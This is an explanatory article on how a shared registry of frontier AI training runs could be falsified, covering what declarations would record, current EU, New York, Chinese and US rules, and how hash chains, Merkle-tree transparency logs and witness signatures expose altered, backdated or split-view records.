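# What it costs to falsify a shared registry of frontier AI training runs

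## What would a shared registry of AI training runs record, and how could it be falsified?

A registry of AI training runs is a shared record in which developers or governments state which large models they have trained, how much computation each one took, and what hardware they used. During training, computers adjust a model's internal numbers, called weights, by passing huge amounts of data through it. For the most capable models, called frontier models, training occupies thousands of specialised chips for months. Researchers in AI governance have proposed registries for a single government that wants to know what the companies under its jurisdiction are building, and for groups of states that have agreed to limit or report large training runs and need a common account of what each has done.

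Each item in such a record is a declaration, a signed statement by a developer or a state about one training run or one stock of chips. The party that makes it is the declarer, and any party that checks it or relies on it is a verifier. Similar registers already exist within single jurisdictions. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) lists American and European examples for drugs, medical devices, industrial chemicals, nuclear material and dangerous pathogens. One agency keeps the database, and for pathogens inspectors also confirm what laboratories disclose. Few people worry that the agency will secretly rewrite an entry. Rival states have no agency that they both trust in this way. If either the United States or China held the only copy, the other could not know whether an entry had been changed since it was made.

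### What a declaration would contain

There is no agreed form for a declaration, but the proposals overlap enough to sketch one. It would give the declarer's name, the run's start and end dates, the amount of computation, a description of the chips and the site, and hashes (short digital fingerprints) of the checkpoints, which are the copies of the weights that developers save at intervals during training. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026), a design for users who want to know where a downloaded model came from, includes much of this: start and end times, the type of chip, a checksum of the training logs, and fingerprints of the run's output files. It also includes the identity of the data, the code and the main training settings.

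The national registry proposed by McKernon and colleagues would also record information useful to a regulator, such as the model's parameter count, data provenance, security measures and test results. But it would have one entry per model, and one per run would suit a treaty on training better. Developers would file before public deployment, so a large run would not have to appear if the resulting model never left the company.

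The central figure in any declaration is the training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train the model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). It is the product of the number of chips, the peak speed of each chip, the share of that peak achieved in practice (the utilisation), and the running time.

Suppose a developer accurately declares a training run on 100,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second and a utilisation of 40 per cent. Together the chips perform 4×10^19 operations per second, or about 3×10^26 operations over 87 days. Ninety days after filing the declaration, the developer wishes it had declared 9×10^25, because that figure is just under the 10^26 threshold that the parties to the agreement have set.

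The worry is about what models can do, and counting operations measures that only indirectly. McKernon and colleagues would prefer to sort models by tests of capability, but in 2024 they judged such tests inadequate. They used stand-ins instead, namely model size, the amount of training data and compute, which all rise together with capability in ways that researchers have charted as "scaling laws". In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) chose a compute limit as one of their test cases, partly because it breaks down into things a verifier can check, such as the number of chips and the power they draw.

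The amount of computation used in training is a rough proxy for risk, as its advocates acknowledge. Scher and Thiergart say the size of pre-training (the first and usually the largest stage of training) is "sometimes" a proxy for risk, and they expect that agreements may later have to cover further training and the running of finished models. McKernon and colleagues want extra caution about models for fields such as biotechnology, even when those models fall below every threshold. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, add that a verifier can prove beyond doubt that a model took fewer than some number of operations and still not know whether the limit addresses the danger that prompted it. So a registry can accurately record compute and still be of little use for safety, and better record-keeping will not fix this because the problem is with the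 rule.

### Who would hold the record

McKernon and colleagues want each country's government to oversee one central database directly, outsourcing as little as possible. Developers would confirm or update their entries twice a year. Fines would be a percentage of annual turnover, and third-party users of a model would have to check that its developer had registered it. Their headline recommendation for protecting the record is that it be "pragmatically confidential and secure". That suits a database that outsiders might break into, but it does not by itself settle what happens when the registry's keeper is under suspicion. Rivals sharing a registry would have to settle that question, although a domestic scheme can leave it open.

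In what Scher and Thiergart call compute accounting, each data centre keeps a registry of what its own chips have been doing, lets verifiers confirm that the registry is correct, and then argues that too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a forbidden run. The registry is therefore kept by the party the verifier doubts, which Scher and Thiergart assume is a well-resourced state trying to get round the agreement. They are confident in the approach because verifiers can check entries against the physical world, for instance by re-running part of the declared work.

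Baker and colleagues distinguish between declared (self-reported) and undeclared uses of compute. For declared uses, verifiers have to establish that models and their outputs were produced as claimed and have the properties the rules require. For undeclared uses, they have to account for the activity of every known data centre and check that nobody is hiding others, or a large scattered collection of chips. A full set of declarations would therefore have to cover who has which chips as well as what the chips did. The evidence would come from up to six largely independent layers: features built into the chips, taps on the network between them, sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. The framework sets out what has to be true of the declarations but leaves open who stores them.

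The concerns about tampering in this literature are mostly about hardware. Scher and Thiergart fear that an attacker could extract the secret key from a chip and fake its location, and Baker and colleagues list tamper-proof server enclosures among the engineering problems that remain open. Neither of their summaries sets out a way to stop a stored declaration from being changed later. This focus is understandable, since preserving a registry's entries is useless if nobody can check them against reality. But an inspector's confirmation of a declaration is also useless if the declaration is changed afterward.

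Designs that do specify a protected record come from a less political field, the study of how to prove where a machine-learning result came from. In *SciCheck* (2026), a scientist posts the full specification of a run to a tamper-evident ledger, one where any change can be detected, before training begins. The ledger keeps every posted specification and its verdict, so the scientist cannot hide failed attempts. However, *SciCheck* lets the scientist explore beforehand without recording anything. A registry of frontier runs could not allow this, because an unrecorded exploratory run of 3×10^26 FLOP is exactly what the other parties would want to know about.

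### What the law requires now

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to requiring developers to declare a training run. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, a threshold that the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* describes as under review. According to the Commission's *Article 52* page, which gives the text as it stood on 27 July 2026, a provider must notify the Commission without delay, and at most two weeks after its model meets the condition for systemic risk or it becomes known that the model will. The notification must include the information that shows the condition is met, so a compute figure is hard to avoid for a model over the threshold. If a provider doesn't notify the Commission but the Commission learns of the model anyway, it may designate the model on its own initiative.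 The Commission must also ensure that an up-to-date list of such models is published, with allowance for trade secrets.

Article 52 requires no tamper-evident record. The Commission's guidance directs providers to an e-mail address at its AI Office. An e-mail leaves a copy with each party, which is better than a single copy, but if the two ever differ, an outsider has only the parties' word for which is genuine. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the AI Office gained its legal enforcement powers over these providers on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, under a procedure that allows fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

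The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same threshold as the invented case. It defines a frontier model as a broadly trained, general-purpose model that took more than 10^26 operations to train, and it counts any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning towards the total. An honest figure may well grow after the first declaration as the developer continues to work on the model, but it should shrink only if the first figure was a mistake.

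The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) reports that the state opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026. The National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* adds that the Department of Financial Services, which runs the portal, has told large developers to register by the day the law takes effect. A developer is large if its annual revenue is above $500 million. The same article reports that the attorney general announced an AI enforcement unit on 17 November.

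The form of disclosure in the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) covers a developer's names, offices, principal owners and three people whom officials can contact, but not its training runs or compute. The office publishes the names of those who have filed. A developer that leaves false information uncorrected faces a civil penalty of $1,000 a day, or $90,000 for 90 days. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one when a large developer makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or about its compliance with its own safety framework. It is not obvious that a compute figure alone would count as either kind of statement.

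The Act also requires a developer that redacts parts of a published document to keep the full version in its own custody for five years. Neither this rule nor the provisions on reporting and registration require records to be kept in a way that would reveal alterations.

China's filing system has a different purpose. According to a 2024 description by McKernon and colleagues, it began with rules on recommendation algorithms in 2021, which the government extended in 2022 and 2023. It covers algorithms that generate content or that can sway public opinion or mobilise people. Their developers must file basic data within ten days of publication, such as the provider's name, the field of application and a self-assessment. McKernon and colleagues do not mention training compute among the items filed, or describe any protection against later changes to a filing.

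The United States briefly had a rule closer to a declaration of training runs. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in 2023 and President Trump rescinded in January 2025, required developers to notify the government of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. For those with dual-use capabilities, it also called for reports on current and planned training, the security of the training process, who owned the weights, and the results of adversarial tests. McKernon and colleagues noted that no existing model had reached the threshold by September 2024. The security items they list covered the training and the weights, but not the integrity of the reports once the government had them.

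### Hashes, signatures and append-only records

Every design meant to do better uses three tools. The first is a hash, a short, fixed-length fingerprint of data. The common standard SHA-256 turns any file, whether one line of text or several terabytes of weights, into 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing one digit of a declaration gives a hash with no visible relation to the old one.

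A forger would need around 2^256 attempts, or 10^77, to find a second text with the same hash as a document somebody else wrote. The developer in the invented case has an easier task because it writes both versions. It could prepare an honest declaration and a false one in advance, then vary harmless details in each, such as the spacing, until a version of one had the same hash as a version of the other. That would take about 2^128 attempts, or 3×10^38. Each attempt takes many operations, but even if it took only one, the search would need roughly a trillion times the computation of the training run itself.

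So nobody attacks the arithmetic. The weak point is where the hash is kept. If it sits beside the declaration in the same database, whoever changes the declaration simply computes a new hash and changes that too. A hash protects a record only when someone outside the forger's reach holds a copy. (A declarer can also publish the hash first and the text later, which cryptographers call a commitment.)

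A digital signature ties a statement to its author. The author signs a text with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. Only the secret key can produce a valid signature, and a signature on one text is not valid for any other text. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* signs each claim and binds it to the hash of the model's files, so that users can confirm that the claim belongs to the exact files on their machine. *AIBoMGen* (2026) does much the same with a platform that runs the training job and generates the record during training. A verifier then compares the model's files with the stored hashes. That prototype handles small classification and regression tasks. No neutral platform of this kind exists for frontier training, and developers write their own records.

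Signatures stop a registry's keeper from forging declarations in someone else's name, as long as that party's key stays secret. They do much less to stop a declarer from replacing its own declaration. The developer in the invented case still has its key, so it can validly sign a new declaration that gives 9×10^25 and any date it likes. If a verifier had kept a copy of the original with its valid signature, that copy would prove that the developer once signed the figure of 3×10^26, but not that the developer ever filed it or which statement came first. The developer could say it was a draft it had withdrawn.

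To settle the order of statements, a registry needs its third tool, an append-only record. It works like a bound ledger with numbered pages, in which a clerk corrects a mistake by writing a new line and leaving the old one legible. Registry entries need updating: McKernon and colleagues want updates twice a year, and New York requires a new disclosure statement after any material change. In an ordinary database, an update may overwrite the earlier entry, and afterwards an honest correction and a forgery look alike. An append-only record keeps both figures in the order they arrived, so the declarer has to explain the difference. Clerks can't overwrite entries while the rule is on, but whoever administers the machine can switch it off, so the parties need some way to notice.

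### Six kinds of falsification

A registry can be made misleading in several ways that require different accomplices, so "tamper-proof" is an imprecise description. In the table, the keeper is whoever runs the registry. An intruder who controls the keeper's systems can do whatever the keeper can.

| Kind | What happens | Who has to take part |
|---|---|---|
| False entry | The declaration is untrue on the day the declarer files it. | The declarer |
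| Omission | The declarer carries out a run, or holds chips, and files nothing. | The declarer |
| Later alteration | Someone changes the content of an entry that the registry has already accepted. | The keeper, and also the declarer where entries carry signatures |
| Backdating | An entry goes in with a date earlier than its real one. | The declarer, and also the keeper where the registry stamps the dates |
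| Split view | Some parties see one version of the record while others see a different one. | The keeper |
| Suppression | The keeper refuses, delays or removes another party's declaration. | The keeper |

False entry and omission happen before the ledger can protect anything, so even a perfect ledger would preserve the lie. Evidence of either has to come from outside the registry, from chips, power meters or people. The remaining four are problems that record-keeping itself should address.

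Deadlines make backdating valuable. A provider that crosses the European threshold in March but doesn't notify the Commission until June would have reason to date the notification March. *SciCheck* also depends on the order of events. It requires the scientist to fix the specification before training, because a specification that could have been added afterwards would prove nothing.

Suppression is the only one of the six whose purpose is to harm another declarer. If a state files everything on time and its filing then disappears, the state looks exactly like one guilty of omission. A rival that keeps the registry, or can pressure the keeper, could easily fabricate a treaty violation this way. A split view is harder to notice than any plain deletion, because each party sees a complete and consistent record and has no reason to complain until it compares that record with another party's. A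 keeper could also combine a split view with alteration by continuing to show 3×10^26 to the inspectors who remember that figure while showing 9×10^25 to everyone who asks for the first time.

In the invented case, a developer that holds its own signing key files a true declaration and later changes the total compute from 3×10^26 to 9×10^25. It must also change at least one other entry, because 100,000 chips running for 87 days at 40 per cent utilisation still multiply out to the original total. It could cut the run to 26 days, the chips to 30,000 or the utilisation to a poor 12 per cent. A shorter run would also need new training logs and a new checksum. A developer that controls its own files can do all this without much difficulty. The change would not bring the run under the European threshold, since 9×10^25 is still nine times that level.

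The alteration succeeds if, from the ninetieth day on, every verifier who consults the registry finds 9×10^25 and nobody can prove it ever contained a different figure. If the registry is an ordinary database in a single office, the developer needs one cooperative administrator or one stolen password, and the luck that nobody kept a copy showing the original figure.

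## How does a cryptographic log make a changed record visible?

In the invented case, one cooperative administrator is enough to falsify a record because all the evidence is on one machine. A cryptographic log leaves some of that evidence with other people whenever a record is filed. *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (Haber and Stornetta, 1991) describes a way to do this, originally meant to let inventors prove when they had written down an idea.

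"How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document" starts with a scheme it calls a digital safety-deposit box. The client sends a document to a time-stamping service, which records the date and keeps a copy. Sending only a hash keeps the document private, and if the service signs the hash and the date and returns them, it no longer has to store anything. But a dishonest service can still sign a false date for a favoured client.

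### Linking each entry to the one before it

Their solution relies on the fact that nobody can predict who will file next, or what. The service numbers the requests as they arrive and answers request n with a signed certificate, C(n):

```
C(n) = ( n, t(n), id(n), y(n), L(n) )
L(n) = ( t(n-1), id(n-1), y(n-1), H(L(n-1)) )
```

Here t is the time, id is the client's number, y is the hash of the client's document, and L is the link. The link contains the time, client number and document hash from the previous request, plus a hash of the previous link. That link contains a hash of the one before it, so each certificate depends on every earlier request. After the next request comes in, the service also tells the client who made that request.

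Suppose a developer declares 3×10^26 FLOP in the second entry of such a registry, and a rival state files the third. The rival's certificate then contains the hash of the developer's declaration. Ninety days later, the developer and the administrator can issue a new second certificate for 9×10^25 FLOP, but a verifier who doubts it can ask the rival for the third certificate and find that the hashes don't match. The verifier can then ask whoever filed fourth and fifth. Haber and Stornetta conclude that the only possible fraud is a chain of false certificates longer than the most suspicious challenger would check. That would be hard in a registry with a few known members, because the later certificates belong to parties who would like to catch the developer.

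The scheme needs at least some clients to keep their certificates. Haber and Stornetta eased this requirement by linking each request to several earlier ones, so that a challenger who can't reach the next client can try another. Checking can also be slow, since a challenger who trusts only one certificate in every thousand may have to follow a thousand links.

The data structure behind this kind of record is much older than Bitcoin, as Budish (2024) points out in *Trust at Scale*, though people now associate it with cryptocurrency. Bitcoin introduced a way for anonymous strangers to agree on what goes into the record.

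### Building a tree from eight declarations

Bayer, Haber and Stornetta (1992), in *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping*, replaced the chain with a tree of hashes, a structure that Ralph Merkle had used in 1980 for a directory of encryption keys. It reduces the number of steps in a check from N to the logarithm of N. Laurie, Langley and Kasper (2013), in *Certificate Transparency*, used such a tree for a public log of website certificates, the files that let a browser tell a real site from an impostor. The current rules are those of Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, who note that the same mechanism could log any kind of data. Applied to eight declarations, D1 to D8, their rules give this tree:

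```
                      ROOT
               /                \
          H1234                  H5678
         /     \                /     \
      H12       H34          H56       H78
      / \       / \          / \       / \
    H1   H2   H3   H4      H5   H6   H7   H8
    |    |    |    |       |    |    |    |
    D1   D2   D3   D4      D5   D6   D7   D8
```

The operator builds it from the bottom:

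1. Put a byte with the value 0 in front of each declaration and hash the result. This gives H1 to H8.
2. Take the hashes in pairs. Put a byte with the value 1 in front of each pair and hash again, so that H1 and H2 give H12.
3. Do the same with the four results, which gives H1234 and H5678.
4. Do it once more with those two. The result is the root.

That makes 15 hashes in all. Without different prefix bytes for declarations and pairs of hashes, someone could present H1 followed by H2 as a declaration, and it would also hash to H12. The order of the entries matters too, because swapping D1 and D2 would change H12 and every hash above it.

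The number of entries does not have to be a power of two. With seven declarations there is no H8, so H7 goes up a level alone and joins H56 there.

The operator then signs the root together with the number of entries and the time. This signed statement is the log head. The root is only 32 bytes, but changing any character in any of the eight declarations would change it.

### Two short proofs

A verifier who holds the developer's declaration, D2, can check whether it is in the log. The operator sends an inclusion proof, which for D2 consists of H1, H34 and H5678. The verifier hashes D2 to get H2, joins it with H1 to get H12, joins that with H34 to get H1234, and joins that with H5678. If the result equals the root in the log head, D2 is the second entry in the log.

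The proof for one entry in a log of eight takes three hashes, or 96 bytes. Each doubling of the log adds one hash, so a log of a million entries needs about twenty. A registry of frontier training runs will probably never grow that large, but a registry of individual chips could, since the run in the invented case alone used 100,000.

An inclusion proof shows that one entry is in the log at one moment. To check that the operator has only added to the log since an earlier date, the verifier needs a consistency proof. Suppose the verifier kept the log head from the day the log had four entries, when the root was H1234. The log now has eight entries, and the operator sends a single hash, H5678. The verifier hashes H1234 and H5678 together and compares the result with the new root. If they match, the first four entries are unchanged. The verifier can check this without seeing any of the declarations.

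The proof is that short because four entries exactly fill one branch of the tree. A verifier who kept the head for three entries would need four hashes (H3, H4, H12 and H5678), using H12 and H3 to rebuild the old root and all four to rebuild the new one. According to Laurie and colleagues, the maximum number of hashes in a consistency proof is the base-2 logarithm of the number of entries, rounded up, plus one, which is 21 for a million entries.

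### Changing the second entry

On the ninetieth day, the developer signs a new version of D2 with the total at 9×10^25, and the operator replaces the old version with it. This changes H2, H12, H1234 and the root. The other eleven hashes stay the same. The operator signs a new log head for eight entries.

Now the verifier who kept the four-entry head asks for a consistency proof. The operator has to supply a hash that gives the new root when joined to the old H1234. The genuine H5678 doesn't work, because joining it to the old H1234 gives the old root. The operator made the new root by joining H5678 to a different H1234. If any other value worked, two different inputs to the hash function would have the same output, which the function is supposed to rule out. The check therefore fails at the last comparison, whatever proof the operator supplies.

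A verifier who kept the original declaration, D2, can also detect the change by combining it with H1, H34 and H5678 to recompute the root. The result is the old root, which no longer matches the one on display.

A newcomer has neither, so it does not notice the change. It downloads the altered D2, asks for an inclusion proof, receives H1, H34 and H5678, and computes a root that matches the new one.

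### The cost of defeating the hash

To pass the old checks, the forger would need an altered declaration with the same hash as the original. Every hash above it in the tree would then stay the same, so log heads kept by other people would not reveal the change. Finding such a declaration takes about 2^256 attempts if someone else wrote the original (a second preimage), but only about 2^128 if the declarer writes both versions (a collision).

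The declarer's search is much shorter because it can compare every variant of the honest text with every variant of the false one. With 2^128 variants of each text, there are 2^256 pairs, and each pair has a one in 2^256 chance of sharing a hash, so the declarer can expect about one match.

Haber and Stornetta pointed out that time-stamps, unlike signatures, face a threat from the text's own author. A signer normally wants its signatures to be secure and so has reason to follow the rules, but a time-stamping client or service may be trying to cheat. Their security proofs therefore need a hash function for which even someone who writes both texts cannot find a collision, while a weaker kind is enough for signatures.

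They also observed that a strict format makes a forger's search harder, because the forger needs two documents that both make sense. A strict format would probably not help much here. A declaration form may leave little freedom in the dates and chip counts, but it would also contain hashes of checkpoints and training logs. The developer could change an insignificant bit in one of those files, which nobody else has seen, and get a new variant of the declaration each time.

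The security therefore has to come from the size of the search, and Bitcoin provides a useful measure of it. Bitcoin's miners compete to add entries to its ledger by computing SHA-256 as fast as they can. Each attempt applies the function twice, and the network's total rate is its difficulty setting times 2^32, divided by 600 seconds (*What Is Hash Rate?*). EconoTimes' *Bitcoin Mining Difficulty Rises 7.61% as Weak Fees Pressure Miners* (2026) gives a difficulty of 145.09 trillion on 27 November 2026, which works out at 1.04×10^21 attempts per second. The Turkish news report *Bitcoin ağındaki işlem gücü kritik seviyede* puts the rate for the same week at a similar 1,000 to 1,100 exahashes per second (an exahash is 10^18 attempts).

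Each attempt takes two evaluations, so the rate doubles to about 2.1×10^21 evaluations per second. At that speed, 2^128 evaluations would take about 5.2 billion years, which is longer than the Earth has existed. Finding a second preimage would take nearly 2×10^48 years.

These figures assume that nobody finds a mathematical shortcut, and people have found shortcuts before. In 1991 Haber and Stornetta thought Ronald Rivest's hash function MD4 seemed reasonably secure. Within a few years, cryptographers could produce MD4 collisions on an ordinary computer. As Haber and Stornetta noted, such a break does more harm to a record than to a payment system. Payments made before the break remain valid, but every earlier time-stamp becomes doubtful.

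The operator can remedy this by entering the existing declarations in a new log that uses a stronger hash function, together with the evidence that they were in the old log, before the old function fails. Bayer and colleagues corrected the original version of this idea, which re-stamped only the old certificates. The documents must be included too, because someone who can find collisions in the old function could otherwise attach a different document to an old certificate. Under the rules of Laurie and colleagues, a log can never change its hash function, so its operator would have to freeze it and open another. The parties to an agreement meant to last for decades should expect to do this at least once.

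### Why the operator can rebuild the tree, and what stops it

The forger doesn't have to break the hash function if nobody can compare the new tree with the old one. In the invented case, the operator recomputed four hashes. In a log with a million entries, it would recompute 21. Even rebuilding a million-entry tree from scratch takes about two million hashes, which a laptop can compute in seconds. (Proof of work is an attempt to make this recomputation require much more computation.) The operator also holds the signing key, so the rebuilt log has a valid signature and passes every internal test.

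Older log heads held by other people protect the record. In *Cryptographically Secure Digital Time-Stamping to Support Trust Management*, Haber and Stornetta say that their scheme depends on one-way hash functions and on the reliable availability of certain hash values. With SHA-256, the first condition appears to be met for now. The second depends on whether specific people have kept those values, which a registry's members would have to arrange themselves.

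How much a verifier can show after the ninetieth day depends on what it kept:

| What the verifier kept | What it can show |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Nothing. Every check passes. |
| The head for one entry, from before the developer filed | Nothing. That head covers only D1, which has not changed. |
| The head for four entries | Something in the first four entries has changed. The head alone does not identify which entry, or what it used to contain. |
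| The head for four entries, the original D2, and its inclusion proof (H1 and H34) | The log once contained a signed declaration of 3×10^26 FLOP as its second entry. |

To detect a change, a verifier therefore needs a head from after the declaration and before the alteration. Each head covers every entry up to that point, so a verifier that checks each new head for consistency with the last can discard the older ones and still detect a change. Keeping the declarations too is better, because the verifier can then prove what the old figure was. A few hundred entries of a few kilobytes each would take up only a few megabytes.

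Because the operator signed the old head, the verifier can show others that the record changed without asking them to trust its own records. It can publish the signed head next to the entries now on display, and anyone can hash the first four and see that they don't produce the signed root. The operator could try to avoid this by refusing to hand over the entries. Laurie and colleagues advise treating a long refusal as misbehaviour, although it is weaker evidence than two conflicting signed statements. An operator caught by a mismatch might also claim that someone had stolen its key, which wouldn't restore trust in the log but would make it harder to tell who was to blame.

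If nobody kept an earlier head of the log, the registry is no safer than an ordinary database. The developer needs the help of only one administrator, and the false figure will have a valid proof that makes it look genuine. If five governments each kept a head, the developer has to tamper with the files of all five. Alternatively, the operator could create a split view, showing those five the old tree and everyone else the altered one. To detect this, the parties must compare heads or use witnesses, who are independent parties that sign a head only if it extends the last one they saw.

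Printing a head also keeps it out of the operator's reach. Bayer and colleagues proposed newspaper advertisements, because libraries in many places keep newspapers on microfilm and nobody could alter all the copies. Surety, a company, has run a hash chain based on Haber and Stornetta's principles since 1995. Decentralized Thoughts' *The first blockchain or how to time stamp a digital document* (2020) includes photographs from 2018 of Haber with a copy of the New York Times that contains the chain's hash at the time. A registry could also place its heads in another digital record that is hard to rewrite, a practice called anchoring.

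### How far a log limits backdating

The operator of a log writes the date on each entry, and the tree doesn't ensure that the date is correct. Retained log heads limit how wrong it can be. In the earlier example, a provider crosses the European threshold in March and files in June under a March date. Anyone with a log head from April or May can check that the entry was missing then, because the operator can't insert it without changing the root.

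The limit is tighter when the operator issues heads more often. Haber and Stornetta pointed out that their chain places a document only between the requests before and after it, so it works best when documents arrive often relative to the precision people need. Frontier training runs are rare, so a registry might go weeks without a declaration. With only a chain, someone could then backdate a declaration by weeks. Laurie and colleagues avoid this by requiring a log to issue a freshly dated head at regular intervals, even if no new entries have arrived.

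An operator that accepts a submission gives the submitter a signed, timestamped receipt and promises to add the entry within a fixed period, called the maximum merge delay. Suppose the delay is 24 hours and other parties collect a head every day at noon. If an entry is missing from Monday's head but present in Tuesday's, the earliest date it can carry is noon on Sunday, because an earlier date would mean the operator had broken its promise. The operator can therefore backdate an entry by at most almost two days. This is little use to a provider that is three months late, but it might make one that missed a two-week deadline by a day appear to have met it. The rules don't fix the length of the delay, so a registry could set a shorter one.

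The receipt also gives a declarer some protection against suppression. If a state files its declaration and later finds the entry missing, the receipt is signed evidence against the operator. If the operator refuses to issue a receipt, the state has no such evidence and would need to file in front of other parties.

All these limits concern the date of filing. A log can show that a declaration existed by a certain day, but the developer may have written it long before, and the log doesn't record when the training took place. Bayer and colleagues describe a way to set an earliest date as well. A document that mentions an event nobody could have predicted must have been written after it. A registry could require every declarer to copy the latest log head into its declaration before signing it. The signature would then have to fall between that head and the next one that covers the entry, so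 a developer could no longer sign two versions in January and choose in June which to file.

### What existing logs attest

Logs of this kind are in everyday use. *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues, 2025) says that the original log for website certificates was a response to a 2011 break-in at DigiNotar, which issued such certificates. The log lets a website's owner look for certificates they never asked for, though it does not stop a company from issuing a bad one.

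Software developers have adopted the same method, although their logs differ in what they record and who can check it. transparency.dev's *Transparency Logs* describes several. Each entry in the checksum database for the Go programming language gives a code package's name, version and hash. Anyone can check that each version has only one hash, and so that everyone who downloads it gets the same code, but not whether the code is good. Sigstore, a service for signing open-source software, logs each signature with the identity of the account used to make it. Only the account's owner can tell whether the signature is legitimate or was made by someone who broke into the account. The firmware log for a small computer called USB Armory records the source code and tools used to build each release, so anyone can repeat the build and check whether the result has the same hash.

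Meiklejohn and colleagues have extended Sigstore to AI models. The publisher signs a model's files, and the signature goes into Sigstore's log, Rekor. A user who downloads the model can then be sure of getting the same version as everybody else. If the publisher also watches the log for signatures it did not make, users have some protection against an intruder replacing the model. Neither the signature nor the log is evidence of how much computation the training took. Meiklejohn and colleagues also propose that the developer publish a hash tree of its training dataset, so that it can later prove whether a particular item was in it.

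Adoption may be a bigger obstacle than the mathematics. Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models, offered publishers an older way to sign their files, but fewer than 2 per cent of its models used it, according to research cited by Meiklejohn and colleagues. That method, unlike Sigstore, required publishers to look after their own keys. A registry under a treaty could refuse unsigned declarations, so low uptake among volunteers is a weak guide to how states would behave.

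The operator of an ordinary log can prove that an entry is present, but not that a search has returned every matching entry. If the developer honestly revises its figure, the revision becomes the ninth entry and the original stays as the second. A verifier who asks the operator for the developer's declarations might receive only one of them, with a valid proof. transparency.dev therefore recommends that anyone who relies on a log's contents download every entry, which is easy for a registry of training runs.

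Someone also has to read the entries to catch false ones, and this check is weaker for a registry of training runs than for the other logs. A website's owner knows which certificates it requested and has good reason to report a false one. The party that declares a compute figure knows the most about it but also has a reason to misstate it.

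## How many parties must collude to show two versions of a log?

A verifier that keeps its log heads can detect any change to the history it has been following, but it can't tell from those heads whether everyone else is following the same history. An operator can therefore create a split view by building two trees and signing heads for both.

Suppose the developer in the invented case signs two declarations on the day it files, a true one for 3×10^26 FLOP and a false one for 9×10^25. The operator makes the true one the second entry in tree A and the false one the second entry in tree B, then adds every later declaration to both trees. The operator shows tree A to one state because its inspectors have counted the developer's chips. It shows tree B to a rival state whose inspectors have never been inside the developer's facilities.

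Both states can run every check and find nothing wrong. The rival's inclusion proof for the declaration of 9×10^25 FLOP leads to the root the operator signed. Consistency proofs also pass, because the operator has only ever added entries to tree B. Keeping old heads doesn't help the rival, since they all come from tree B.

In *Building a Transparent Keyserver*, Valsorda shows how to add a log to a service that hands out encryption keys. He considers a log without protection against split views little more than a complicated signature scheme.

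### Comparing log heads

The simplest remedy is for the two states to compare heads. If each has a head for eight entries, one can read its root's 64 characters to the other over the telephone. Two different roots for the same number of entries, both signed by the operator, prove that the operator signed two histories. Anyone can confirm this without trusting either state.

If one state has a head for eight entries and the other has one for ten, they could ask the operator for a consistency proof, but a dishonest operator would stall. If the second state has downloaded all ten entries, it can check without the operator by computing the root of the first eight and comparing it with the first state's head.

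If the operator shows tree A to five states and tree B to five others, one comparison of tree heads between any state in the first group and any state in the second is enough to expose the split. The states need a channel that the operator doesn't control, and they have to keep comparing, because a split can begin at any entry.

Comparing heads doesn't work for a party that is cut off from the others. Dahlberg, in *Follow up from weekly meet*, gives the example of the San Bernardino iPhone, which the FBI held while seeking Apple's help to unlock it. A log of Apple's software updates could have shown whether the company had made a special one for that phone, but the phone had no way to compare heads with anyone. An inspector's laptop inside a sealed data centre would be in the same position. Such a device can still check signatures that other parties, called witnesses, have already put on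 a head.

### One witness signature, step by step

Verifiers accept a head only when enough witnesses have signed it. The *Transparency Log Witness Protocol*, a specification for witness software, lists the checks behind each signature. Suppose a witness last signed the head for four entries, and the log now has eight:

1. The operator sends the old size (4), a consistency proof (here just H5678) and the new signed head for eight entries.
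2. The witness checks that it knows this log and that the operator's signature is valid.
3. It checks that the log has not shrunk and that the old size matches the last head it signed. If the old size doesn't match, the witness refuses and replies with the size it has on file.
4. It checks the consistency proof against its stored root, H1234, and the new root. If the old and new sizes were equal, it would require identical roots.
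5. It stores the new head in place of the old one.
6. It signs the new head together with the current time and returns the signature.

The witness must store the new head before it returns the signature, and nothing may interrupt it between checking the old size and storing the new head. Otherwise, two requests arriving together could leave the older head stored, and the witness might later sign a different continuation.

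In the split view, a witness that has signed a head of tree A with two or more entries will reject tree B at step 4. It may also keep the rejected request, which bears the operator's signature, as possible evidence.

A witness does little work, since it stores one head per log and never receives the declarations. Valsorda reports that collecting signatures from his witnesses adds less than a second. But a witness can't verify that an entry is true. Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* makes this point about firmware logs, where a witness can't distinguish legitimate firmware from any other kind.

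A new witness has no earlier head to compare with, so it accepts the first head it receives without a proof. An operator could therefore show it an altered tree at that point. The same is true of a witness that has lost its stored heads, so a registry should treat replacing or resetting a witness as a serious event.

The timestamp in a witness's signature prevents another attack, which Sigsum (2021), a project that builds logs for signed software, described in its design notes. The operator maintains one honest tree but keeps sending one state an old head, so that state never sees the latest entries. The heads don't conflict, so nobody can prove misbehaviour afterwards. Frontier runs are so rare that a registry with nothing new for weeks would look normal. If every head must have recent witness signatures, the state will notice that its own is stale. Valsorda's first version left this check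 out, and he later noted that adding it takes about 15 lines of code.

### The number of dishonest witnesses

Suppose a registry has n witnesses, and a head counts as final once a quorum of k witnesses has signed it. To keep two histories apart from the start, the operator needs k signatures on the head of each, or 2k signatures from n witnesses. At least 2k − n witnesses must therefore sign both heads, and they must all be dishonest, because an honest witness never signs both. The attacker also needs the log's signing key, because a witness refuses a head that the log hasn't signed.

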